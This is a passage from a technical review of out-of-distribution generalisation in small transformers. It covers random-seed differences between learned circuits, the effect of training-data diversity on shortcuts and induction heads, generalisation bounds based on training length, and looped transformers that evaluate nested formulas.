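Using only one attention layer sometimes works better. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Again, only some of the transformers used the second attention layer, but here the ones that didn't use it did better on longer lists.

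Two-stage transformers made errors when many numbers were close to the minimum. In a list of 16, only about 0.2 other numbers on average lie within 50 of the minimum, while in a list of 1,024 roughly a dozen do. Single-stage transformers coped better with such crowding but worse with repeated numbers. One possible reason is that copies of a competing number add up in attention. If the minimum has an attention score of a₁ and each of n copies of another number has a score of a₂, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

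a₁ − a₂ > log n

The second layer may help produce this larger difference. But repeats are still uncommon at these lengths, since a given number occurs only 0.25 times on average in a list of 1,024. Longer lists therefore mainly expose the weakness of the two-stage solution.

The third task was to give change greedily, by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 20, the remainders are 8, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The transformers were trained on sets of eight coins. As in sorting, those that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better with larger sets, but the relationship was weaker and the transformers did not fall into two clear groups.

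### Are simpler solutions better?

Many researchers expect training to favour simple solutions, and simple solutions to generalise better. If solutions with fewer attention layers count as simpler, the simpler solutions generalised better in minimum-finding but worse in sorting. In both tasks, accuracy on longer inputs depended on whether the inputs that a solution handled badly became more common with length.

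Learning theory does not guarantee that simpler networks generalise better. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of the whole class of models from which training selects one. If the class is restricted enough, training error is a reliable guide to error on new data. No theorem links an individual network's simplicity to its performance in this way. The classical theorems also assume that new data come from the training distribution, and longer lists do not.

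Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, call the preference for simplicity a "double-edged sword". They model training as a search for the shortest description of the data:

total cost = bits to describe the solution + number of examples × extra bits per example caused by its errors

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits per example to correct its errors, while the intended rule takes 600 bits and makes no errors. The shortcut needs fewer total bits below 1,000 examples, and the rule needs fewer above that. With still more data, a more complex solution may need the fewest bits because it exploits details that hold only in the training data. A preference for simplicity can therefore favour a shortcut or prevent one, depending on the amount of data.

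In the sorting task, both solutions make almost no errors on the training distribution, so more examples of the same kind would barely change which one the formula favours. It would favour the one with the shorter description, but in practice, which solution a network learned depended on tiny differences in its starting weights. It is also unclear which solution is simpler. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that transformers with short token vectors need larger weights to tell the numbers apart with one attention layer. A single-stage solution might then be the more complex one, if complexity is measured by the size of the weights.

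### Differences between random seeds in other tasks

A random seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on counting and addition with hundreds of seeds. For addition, they trained on lengths up to 35 and tested on length 40, with the answers written backwards. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that did well on the longer inputs and one that did badly. The split remained when the researchers measured error on a continuous scale instead of counting exactly correct answers.

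The chance of success rose gradually with network size, so a researcher who trains only one network of each size could mistake the gradual rise for a sudden jump. All the one-layer networks, whatever their width, were perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. These results don't show whether the successful runs used a different algorithm from the failed ones, because Zhao and colleagues compared only the networks' performance.

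The seed can also affect what a network is able to learn later. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 transformers on statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them on a new task about angles. The networks' losses after the initial training were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The result depended on the pairing of starting weights and example order, not on either alone.

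Yang and Park then trained two poor networks to imitate a good network's internal activity, which raised their accuracy after fine-tuning to 0.28 and 0.27. When the poor networks imitated the good network's outputs instead, their accuracy stayed at about 0.07. The difference therefore lay in the internal representations, although this experiment tested new combinations rather than longer inputs.

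### Two mechanisms for tracking state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found two mechanisms by which language models tracked the order of three or five objects. The models read a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements and had to give the order after each one. For example, swapping the first two objects in ABC gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA.

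Some models learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on:

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

The stretch that a layer can summarise doubles each time, so seven rounds cover 100 rearrangements. The researchers call this the associative algorithm.

Other models used the parity-associative algorithm. They first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. For example, three of the six orders of ABC need an even number of swaps and the other three need an odd number. The models then used pairwise combination to choose among the remaining orders.

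In models of the second type, probes could read the parity from early layers, and some early attention heads attended to the rearrangements that change it. Activation patching in the middle layers showed that some of the information about the final order had already moved to the last position, while the rest was still spread over earlier positions. Li and colleagues caution that such patterns are necessary for the two algorithms but do not prove that the models follow them exactly.

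Both types were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Models with the associative algorithm generally remained accurate on longer sequences than the other type did. In the other type, accuracy on the full order fell before accuracy on parity did. Transformers learned parity badly in the experiments of the previous section, but these models received the correct order after every rearrangement during training, which gave them feedback on each intermediate result.

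Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative one if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Li and colleagues also got pretrained Pythia models to switch to the parity-associative algorithm by first training them to predict parity.

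### The clock and the pizza

The best-known debate about equally accurate networks concerns addition with a fixed modulus. The inputs in this task have a fixed length, but the task raises the question of when two networks really use different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied addition modulo 59. Its networks usually placed the numbers on circles, like the hours on a clock face.

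In the "clock" algorithm, a network adds the angles of the two numbers, just as 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. In the "pizza" algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice contains it. For a possible answer c, the two algorithms give these scores, where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

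pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the pizza score is close to 0 when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

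Zhong and colleagues identified the pizza algorithm partly by this dependence on a − b. They also varied how much a network could use learned attention instead of attending equally to both numbers. Networks using either algorithm reached perfect accuracy, but more learned attention favoured the clock. Wider networks needed more of it before they switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock.

Later work disputes that these are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each design and found that the supposed clock networks also placed pairs of numbers on a pizza-like disc and gave answers that depended on a − b. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds as versions of one method, in which each group of neurons narrows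 the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers and the groups together leave only one. Whether two networks use the same algorithm can therefore depend on how abstractly we describe them. The two sorting solutions are easier to tell apart because they give different answers to the same new lists.

### The effect of the learning rule

Networks can also carry out one algorithm with different numbers of neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with various learning rules, meaning ways of calculating each neuron's error signal and turning it into weight changes. Some rules led only to memorisation. All the networks that generalised used the same method based on sines and cosines, but they spread it over different numbers of neurons. If aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights, the effective number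 of neurons is

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

With the common optimiser Adam and weight decay, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer remained in use. When every neuron received an error signal of equal size, the number rose to about 254. Without this change, weight decay shrinks neurons with weak error signals until they contribute almost nothing.

The addition networks that used more neurons were less affected when the researchers deleted some at random. Those that used fewer learned subtraction faster, taking 640 passes through the training data, compared with 1,540 for those that used more and 1,410 for networks trained from scratch. Much of this advantage came from the nearly unused neurons, which were available for the new task. Both kinds of addition network learned multiplication, which doesn't share the same representation of numbers, more slowly than networks trained from scratch.

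## How does the diversity of training data change the learned circuit?

Changing the training data can make a network far more likely to learn one circuit than another, but the data do not fully determine the circuit. Networks trained on identical sorting data have learned different algorithms. Data diversity can mean more examples, symbols, rules or tasks, or longer inputs, and these do not all have the same effect.

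### The ABA and ABB rules

Li and Webb compared several kinds of diversity on one small task. Each input contains a complete example of three tokens, followed by the first two tokens of another. The third token of the complete example repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB), and the network has to finish the other example by the same rule. After "cat dog cat sun map" the answer is "sun", and after "cat dog dog sun map" it is "map". Li and Webb drew new tokens at random for every input, so in the basic task no single token reveals the rule. The network has to detect which tokens in the complete example match and use that to choose between the two tokens of the other example.

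The transformers had the 12-layer design of GPT-2 Small and started from random weights. In the network that Li and Webb analysed, three attention heads in an early layer, which they call symbol abstraction heads, identify the role of the third token. Under ABA these heads attend from the third token to the first, and under ABB to the second. Their outputs are similar for all examples of one rule, whatever the tokens. Activation patching confirmed that the heads affect the answer, since copying their output from an example of one rule into an example of the other shifted the network's answer towards the first example's rule. Both examples ended in the same token, as "dog cat cat" and "cat dog cat" do, so the effect could not come from that token.

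The later layers use the rule to select an answer. To follow this, Li and Webb trained probes on inputs with one rule to predict whether a given query token was the right answer, then tested them on inputs with the other rule. In the first five layers the probes were always wrong, because they had learned to detect the token's role, and the right answer has a different role under the other rule. In the last five layers they were always right. (Pretrained language models apply the rule with other kinds of attention heads.)

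### The flip rate

A network can give the right answers without a general representation of the roles. To measure how general the representation is, Li and Webb averaged the activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA inputs, and did the same for 1,000 ABB inputs built from the same tokens. The difference between the two averages reflects the rule but no particular token. They then took a new ABA input and changed the activity at its third token in every layer:

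new activity = old activity − ABA average + ABB average

For ABB inputs they made the opposite change. The input tokens stay the same. If the network represents the roles in the same way for all tokens, its answer should switch to the one the other rule would give. The flip rate measures how often this happens:

flip rate = (inputs on which the answer switches to the other rule's answer) ÷ (all inputs tested)

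A high flip rate is good evidence of a general representation because Li and Webb's method takes a difference of averages and doesn't search for a direction. Distributed alignment search, described earlier, does search for one, and can find a direction that creates the effect it measures. A low flip rate is harder to interpret. For example, a network might have a separate detector for each repeated token, one for "cat" and another for "dog". It could answer correctly on every input made of familiar tokens, yet the average difference might not change its answers.

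### Four kinds of diversity

| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with low diversity | Flip rate with high diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

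With 200 examples, the networks memorised their training data and failed on new inputs, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem.

Testing only on the training distribution would have missed the effect of tying tokens to roles. Some tokens appeared only in role A during training, and an equal number appeared only in role B. When every token is tied to a role, the network can identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing tokens. As the share of tied tokens rose to 100%, the flip rate fell from 98% to almost nothing, while accuracy on new inputs from the training distribution stayed near its maximum throughout.

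Li and Webb exposed the shortcut by exchanging the tokens' roles at test time. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained without bias still succeeded, while those trained with complete bias failed. With a larger vocabulary, networks succeeded at every level of bias, although the shortcut fitted their training data just as well. This is probably because the shortcut has to store a role for each token, so it must store more as the vocabulary grows, while one comparison can work for all tokens. For the same reason, comparison would score better under Marty and colleagues' formula, which adds the length of a solution to a penalty for its errors.

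Larger vocabularies helped even though the training examples covered a smaller share of the possible inputs. With 50 tokens, the 2 million training examples covered almost a fifth of the roughly 11 million possible inputs. With 10,000 tokens, the same number of examples covered a negligible share, yet the flip rate was close to 100%.

The comparison of rules is harder to interpret because the patterns differed in length as well as number. The two rules were ABA and ABB, while the ten rules were five-token patterns such as ABCBA.

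### Longer training and networks without attention

Li and Webb measured these flip rates when each network first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the networks with 50 and 100 tokens long past that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 50 tokens, the rise took about 6.5 times as many training steps as reaching 95% accuracy. Low diversity therefore delayed the general circuit but did not prevent it.

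A much smaller transformer, with two layers and half a million weights, needed more steps than the large network to reach the same accuracy with 50 tokens, but it had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the less general solution that the large network learned first.

Changes to the architecture made little difference to the flip rate. Transformers with separate feedforward weights at each position reached 100%, as did those that used one set of weights for all three parts of the attention calculation. A version that scored attention with a small network reached about 90%. A plain feedforward network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, and its flip rate depended on the token bias in the same way. It needed about 40,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

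The pattern was similar on a second task, in which the network receives pairs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall" and must output Bob's attribute. Tying every token to one role lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%, and a feedforward network again reached 100%.

Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic circuits. Their evidence supports this for new combinations of familiar tokens at a fixed length. Marcus's networks and those of Lazić and colleagues failed on inputs whose weights training had left unadjusted or made indistinguishable, and Li and Webb did not test such inputs. The feedforward network has a fixed number of input positions, so it could not read a longer sequence however diverse its training data. Its flip rate is also weaker evidence than the transformer's, because the intervention changed its whole hidden state instead of the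 activity at one token. Li and Webb leave open how the feedforward network carries out the computation.

### A race between two circuits

In Li and Webb's task, a small set of rules covers all the training data. Researchers who study in-context learning often train networks on many tasks, and the examples in each input indicate which task applies. A network can memorise the training tasks and recognise which one it has been given, or learn a method that also works for new tasks. The number of training tasks at which networks switch from memorising to the general method is called a task-diversity threshold.

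In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits behind this switch. Two-layer transformers read sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains and predicted the next state. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, through a fixed table of probabilities.

The general circuit is an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and predicts from what followed them, much like the circuit Kazemian and colleagues found for cellular automata. The memorising circuit averages information about neighbouring states over the whole sequence. This average identifies the chain, and a feedforward block then retrieves that chain's probabilities from its weights. When Gibson and colleagues took the average from a sequence of chain B and patched it into the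 network while it processed a sequence of chain A, the network predicted according to chain B. Memorising gives better predictions from short sequences of familiar chains but fails on new chains.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks went straight to memorising. With more, they formed an induction head first. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race. The time an induction head takes to form barely depends on the number of chains, while memorising takes longer when there are more of them. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture:

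prediction = g × (general circuit's prediction) + (1 − g) × (memorising circuit's prediction)

Training raises g if the general circuit currently predicts better than the other circuit. A larger g gives the general circuit larger gradients and the other circuit smaller ones, so the general circuit improves faster. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would have been better in the end. Among 64 networks trained on 94 chains with different random seeds, some formed an induction head early and the others never did.

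Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing one part of the induction head's training, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold.

### When the general circuit disappears

Networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains generalised at first but later switched to memorising and lost the ability to handle new chains. The switch came later with more chains. Gibson and colleagues extrapolate from how steeply this delay grew and estimate that a network of this size would never switch if trained on more than about 7,000 chains, because it could not store enough of them for memorising to give an advantage. A second method gave about 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the block that retrieves the probabilities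 lowered this capacity threshold tenfold.

Longer training destroyed the general solution in the Markov task but produced one in Li and Webb's experiments, probably because the tasks differ. The ABA and ABB rules already give perfect answers on the training data, so memorising can't improve on them. In the Markov task, a network that has memorised the training chains predicts them better than any general method can, so further training pushes it towards memorising.

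*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the same sequence of events by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A memorising solution becomes more complex with every added task, but its advantage in accuracy counts for more as training continues, so it can eventually overtake a simpler general solution. The paper's formula, which has three adjustable parameters, predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training in three settings: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. But the complexity of the two solutions does not seem to be the only factor, because Gibson and colleagues moved the threshold by changing only how fast one circuit learned.

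Adding tasks to a fixed amount of training data also leaves fewer examples of each task, so the two changes are easy to confuse. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) attributes the switch away from memorising to the reduction in data per task, not to the number of tasks itself. Networks continued to retrieve memorised tasks as the number of tasks rose, provided the data per task did not shrink. Wider networks switched only at higher numbers of tasks.

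### How far apart the tasks are

A thousand training tasks may all be nearly the same. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, therefore varied the spread of the tasks as well as their number. Each task was a linear function of ten inputs,

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

and the transformer had to infer it from up to 50 examples of inputs and outputs. The ten weights of a task form an arrow of length 1, so every task is a point on a sphere. Goddard and colleagues drew the training tasks from a cap of this sphere, containing all arrows within a chosen angle of a fixed direction. An angle of 180° covers the entire sphere.

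With angles below about 120°, the transformers did well only on tasks from the cap. Above 120°, they did about equally well on all tasks, including those pointing nearly opposite to the centre of the cap. With noise in the outputs, the threshold was about 135°. The threshold was the same for transformers with two, three and ten layers.

The angle also stayed at about 120° when the number of inputs changed. A 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere for functions of three inputs and about 94% for functions of ten. The angle therefore predicted transfer better than the share of possible tasks that training covered.

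Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 transformers, varying the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 and how widely the tasks were spread. Transformers trained on few tasks failed even on new tasks from the same cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks from that cap but not from elsewhere. Only those trained on many widely spread tasks handled both, so adding tasks to a narrow cap did not produce the general method.

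However, when given only a few examples, transformers trained on a narrow cap did better on tasks from that cap than least squares, the standard general method for fitting a linear function. The best possible predictor for the training tasks would always guess a task from the cap, so a transformer that transfers to the rest of the sphere has not learned that predictor.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves in a simplified setting that diverse training tasks can enable a model to transfer to regions that had zero probability in training, and reports the same result in experiments with GPT-2. But task diversity does not ensure transfer under every kind of change. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transformers failed when the test inputs came from a new distribution, or when the test tasks were orthogonal to all the training tasks.

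### A few long examples or many short ones

A researcher with a fixed number of training tokens can use many short sequences or fewer long ones. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn calculate how this choice affects accuracy on longer inputs.

The proof compares the trained transformer with one that computes the intended rule. It assumes that both round all numbers to a fixed precision and have no positional encoding. As the two read a string, they behave together like a machine that has finitely many states and never returns to one it has left. There is therefore some length C such that, if the two transformers agree on all strings of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings.

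A random string may still fail to reveal a difference between the transformers, because many of its symbols leave the machine where it is. If the alphabet has s symbols, each new symbol moves the machine forward with a probability of at least 1/s until no further change can matter. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a chance of 1/s. With high probability over the choice of N random training strings of up to K symbols,

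error on longer strings ≤ B / (N × a(K))

where B depends mainly on the sizes of the two transformers.

This example uses an alphabet of two symbols and C = 10. The last two columns give the numbers of examples and tokens that guarantee a given error, as multiples of the number of examples needed when the strings are very long.

| Training length K | a(K) | Examples needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
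| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 52 | 622 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | almost 1 | 1.0 | 40 |

The theorem guarantees nothing for strings shorter than 10 symbols, however many examples there are. Just above that length, adding two symbols to each string cuts the number of examples required by a factor of 20. Beyond about 25 symbols, longer strings waste tokens, and adding examples helps more.

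The theorem assumes that a transformer of the trained type can represent the rule exactly. It also replaces gradient descent with an idealised learner that either tries random weights until some fit all the training data or picks any weights that fit. AND satisfies the condition on states because its answer never changes once a 0 appears. Parity doesn't, since it returns to earlier states, and these transformers can't represent majority exactly either. The constants in the bound are too large to give realistic numbers for actual networks.

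Henry and colleagues tested the prediction on ordinary transformers trained by gradient descent. In one task, the network had to report at every position whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had occurred so far, which is an AND of 15 conditions. A random string of 15 letters has about a three in a million chance of containing all of them, while a string of 62 letters has about an 80% chance. A training set of very short strings therefore contains almost no examples where the answer is "true". The other two tasks were to detect whether a string contained a certain number of alternating blocks and list which letters had already followed the current one.

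The researchers varied the number and length of the training strings and tested the networks on strings five times as long. On all three tasks, the training sets that reached 75% accuracy with the fewest tokens typically contained fewer, longer strings. Longer strings also tended to work better when the total number of tokens was equal. A control experiment that equalised the number of positions with feedback showed the same benefit. However, the researchers kept only networks that were perfect on their training data, so some results may rest on a single run out of ten.

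### Which diversity removes which shortcut?

More data of the same kind may not remove a shortcut, because even unlimited new sequences can fit both the shortcut and the intended rule. Similarly, extra copies of three rows of a truth table cannot determine the fourth.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies a copying task in which a special trigger token occurs twice and the network has to output the token that followed the first trigger. In the training data, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. With three tokens in each gap, for example, the answer is at position 5 and the second trigger is at position 9. The answer is always in the middle, so a network can be 100% accurate in training by copying the middle token, without locating the trigger. A network that does this fails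 when the two gaps have different lengths.

Kawata and colleagues measured the diversity of the gaps by a ratio. If q is the share of training sequences with gap length ℓ,

R = (largest value of q/ℓ) ÷ (sum of q/ℓ over all gap lengths)

A single gap length gives R = 1. Ten equally common lengths give 0.34 if they run from 1 to 10 and 0.14 if they run from 10 to 19. For a one-layer transformer with a simplified training procedure, the researchers proved that the network learns to look for the trigger if R is low enough. If R is too high, the network fails on some new sequences even with unlimited training data. In experiments with standard training, more varied gaps had a similar effect.

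This is because the model has to learn the positional shortcut separately for each gap length, as "from position 9, look at 5" or "from position 11, look at 6". Every sequence with the same trigger strengthens the same association with that trigger, whatever its gap. Varied gaps therefore weaken the shortcut without weakening the search for the trigger. Varied triggers have the opposite effect, because each trigger in this model needs its own association. The more triggers there are, the lower R has to be. Li and Webb, by contrast, found that a larger vocabulary favoured the general circuit.

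Some ways of disturbing positions can also have a stronger effect than others. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on questions about coloured shapes. A text might describe a red circle and a green triangle, assign item A to the circle and item B to the triangle, and ask which item is red. Transformers trained on texts with up to eight shapes had perfect accuracy at that length but averaged 37.2% on longer texts. Interchange interventions indicated that they found the answer by its place in the list rather than by its content.

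| Additional training | Accuracy on longer texts |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Meaningless tokens between the pairs | 57.5% |
| Images of the shapes | 69.5% |
| Both | 83.6% |

The meaningless tokens changed the absolute positions but kept the pairs in order, and the transformers still relied mainly on position. In the images, a shape could appear anywhere, so its location did not help predict the answer. After training on images, the transformers mostly matched colours and shapes by content, even when they were given text examples again. No training example contained more than eight shapes. The exact circuit varied with the image encoder and the random seed.

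Diversity can even create a shortcut if the new variation is tied to the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) increased the number of camera viewpoints in a robot's training data from two to ten, but gave each task its own viewpoint. The robot's success rate outside its training conditions fell to zero. The viewpoint identified the task, just as a token tied to one role identified the rule in Li and Webb's experiment. The data need to show each task from several viewpoints, or each token in both roles, to remove the shortcut.

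## Does building logical structure into a network secure transfer?

Varied training data can make an intended rule easier to learn than its shortcuts. Researchers can also build part of the rule into the network, so it has less to learn. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built in much of the rule for evaluating logical formulas. Their transformer has 280 trainable weights and handles formulas of any depth. They first set its weights by hand, except in a small lookup network, and proved that it correctly evaluates every fully bracketed formula of AND, OR and NOT. They then showed that training can find weights that work equally well.

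The network is a looped transformer with a single layer. Each pass evaluates the innermost brackets, so a formula with five levels of nested brackets takes five passes.

### Working through a formula

Take the formula ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), which has 12 tokens and two levels of brackets. Each token enters the network as a list of seven numbers, one for each symbol in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the symbol it is and 0 elsewhere. One pass has five steps:

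1. Count the brackets. An opening bracket counts as +1, a closing bracket as −1 and anything else as 0. The network keeps a running total from left to right, and another from right to left with the signs reversed.
2. Select the deepest parts. Each token gets the larger of its two totals, and the network selects the tokens with the highest value in the row. Every unbroken stretch of selected tokens forms a group.
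3. Gather the tokens. Within each group, attention adds up the lists for the operator and its operands at the operator's position.
4. Look up the value. The feedforward block turns this sum into the gate's output, 0 or 1.
5. Keep the rest. The output replaces the operator, the group's other tokens become lists of zeros, and tokens outside the groups stay as they were.

The first two steps give these values:

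| Token | ( | ( | 1 | OR | 0 | ) | AND | ( | NOT | 0 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total from the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Larger total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Group | – | A | A | A | A | A | – | B | B | B | B | – |

The network needs both totals because the left total alone would miss the closing bracket of each group. In group A, the OR position collects one 1, one 0 and one OR, and the lookup gives 1. In group B, the NOT position collects one 0 and one NOT, and the lookup also gives 1. Apart from blanks, the row is now (1 AND 1).

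In the second pass, every position has a larger total of 1, so the whole row forms a single group. The AND position collects two 1s and one AND, and the lookup gives 1. No brackets remain, so the network stops with the answer "true".

Langedijk and colleagues' networks, even the one with a tree-based positional encoding, failed on formulas with NOT directly before OR when training had left out that combination. In a network that evaluates a formula from the inside out, NOT never acts on an OR, because the OR has already become a 0 or a 1 when the network reaches the NOT. But Langedijk and colleagues' networks had the harder task of finding variable values that make a formula true, which can't be done from the inside out.

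### Learning from two levels of brackets

Ito and colleagues then trained from random weights on formulas with one or two levels of brackets. They did the same for arithmetic modulo 10 and for ListOps, a benchmark of nested operations on digits, such as maximum, minimum, median and sum modulo 10. They tested the successful runs on 100 new problems at each depth from 3 to 30.

| Task | Trainable weights | Successful runs | Longest test input | Accuracy at depths 3–30 |
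|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 280 | 9 of 10 | 7,441 tokens | 100% |
| Arithmetic modulo 10 | 924 | 10 of 10 | 18,085 tokens | 100% |
| ListOps | 4,416 | 9 of 10 | 41,389 tokens | 100% |

Training had to produce exact values, so the network rounded its bracket weights to −1, 0 or 1 and its attention weights to 0 or 1. Rounding blocks gradient descent because a small change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The researchers therefore calculated the gradients as if no rounding had happened, a method called a straight-through estimator. A smoother substitute for rounding made training much less stable.

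To check whether the brackets alone made the tasks easy, Ito and colleagues trained ordinary looped transformers on the same problems and gave them the number of passes to make. Among runs that learned the logical formulas at both training depths, average accuracy at depth 3 was between 50% and 61%, depending on the positional encoding. Guessing gives 50%. The accuracy of a recursive network with 521,611 weights, about 118 times as many as Ito and colleagues' ListOps model, fell from 96% at depth 2 to 67% at depth 3 and 17% at depth 10. Bracketed input alone is therefore not enough. However, many of the ordinary looped transformers had not finished learning arithmetic or ListOps when training ended, so the comparison is strongest for logical formulas.

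### How much of the operation is learned?

| Part of the computation | Fixed by the design | Learned from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the deepest brackets | Running totals from both ends, comparison with the maximum | Whether each of the seven symbols counts as +1, −1 or 0 |
| Gathering tokens | Attention stays inside a group and ignores order | Which symbols attention combines, and where (56 weights) |
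| Gate values | The output must be a single symbol or blank | A lookup table (217 weights) |
| Repetition | The same layer each time, results replace operators, stop when no brackets remain | Nothing |

Training chooses the bracket weights from only 3⁷ = 2,187 settings. The lookup table has eight cases, two for NOT and three each for AND and OR, because the sum at the operator's position is the same for 1 OR 0 and 0 OR 1. All eight cases occur in training, so the network memorises its gates, and the experiment doesn't test whether it could infer a missing truth-table entry.

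The repeated use of these gates transfers, and the network's design supplies that repetition. During training, Ito and colleagues also gave the network the number of passes and the position where the answer should appear. Their proof covers the hand-built version. The trained networks learned the same bracket weights but often different attention weights, so the tests on deep formulas add evidence beyond the proof.

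The same assumptions limit what the design can do. It can't represent "if p then q", because p = 1, q = 0 and p = 0, q = 1 produce the same sum, but the statement is false for the first input and true for the second. It can't evaluate 1 OR 0 AND 0 without brackets, because the totals no longer determine which operator comes first. In ListOps, adjacent bracketed parts would merge into one group, so the researchers inserted a blank after every closing bracket. The design also handles at most three operands per gate and doesn't directly support long addition, in which a carry may pass through every column.

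Parity should suit the design if someone writes it as nested two-bit XORs, because XOR is addition modulo 2 and the network learned addition modulo 10. If the brackets form a balanced tree, 64 bits would need only six passes. But whoever writes the brackets has already broken parity down into two-bit steps, which is the hard part for transformers.

### Training each intermediate step

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, fixed less of the procedure in advance and trained the network to follow it step by step. Each problem was a list of equations modulo 23. For example, x₇ = 20 and x₄₂ = 2 give x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂ = 22, and a later equation might multiply x₂₃ by another variable. The network had to find the value of every variable, and a single wrong value made the whole answer wrong. Training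 problems had up to 32 variables and test problems up to 128.

The network repeats a block of transformer layers, with more passes for longer chains of dependent equations. After each pass, training penalises errors in every variable the network should have been able to calculate by then. The network also converts its activity at each token into discrete symbols, which record the type of token, the variable's name, the operation and the value. The next pass starts from those symbols, so small errors in the activity disappear at every step. The researchers also corrupted some values at random during training, which taught the network to correct mistakes on the next pass.

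| Version | Performance |
|---|---|
| Feedback on final values only | Fails beyond small problems, even at sizes seen in training |
| Written steps | Nearly perfect up to 32 variables, deteriorates rapidly beyond about 40 |
| Repeated block with feedback at each pass | Better, but declines gradually as problems grow |
| The same, with discrete symbols | Substantially better on large problems |
| The same, with practice at correcting errors | Nearly perfect at every size up to 128 |

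The third and fourth versions differ only in the discrete symbols, so comparing them gives good evidence that drifting values caused much of the decline. Correcting errors required more layers in the repeated block, probably because the network has to fix errors from the previous step before it can compute the next one.

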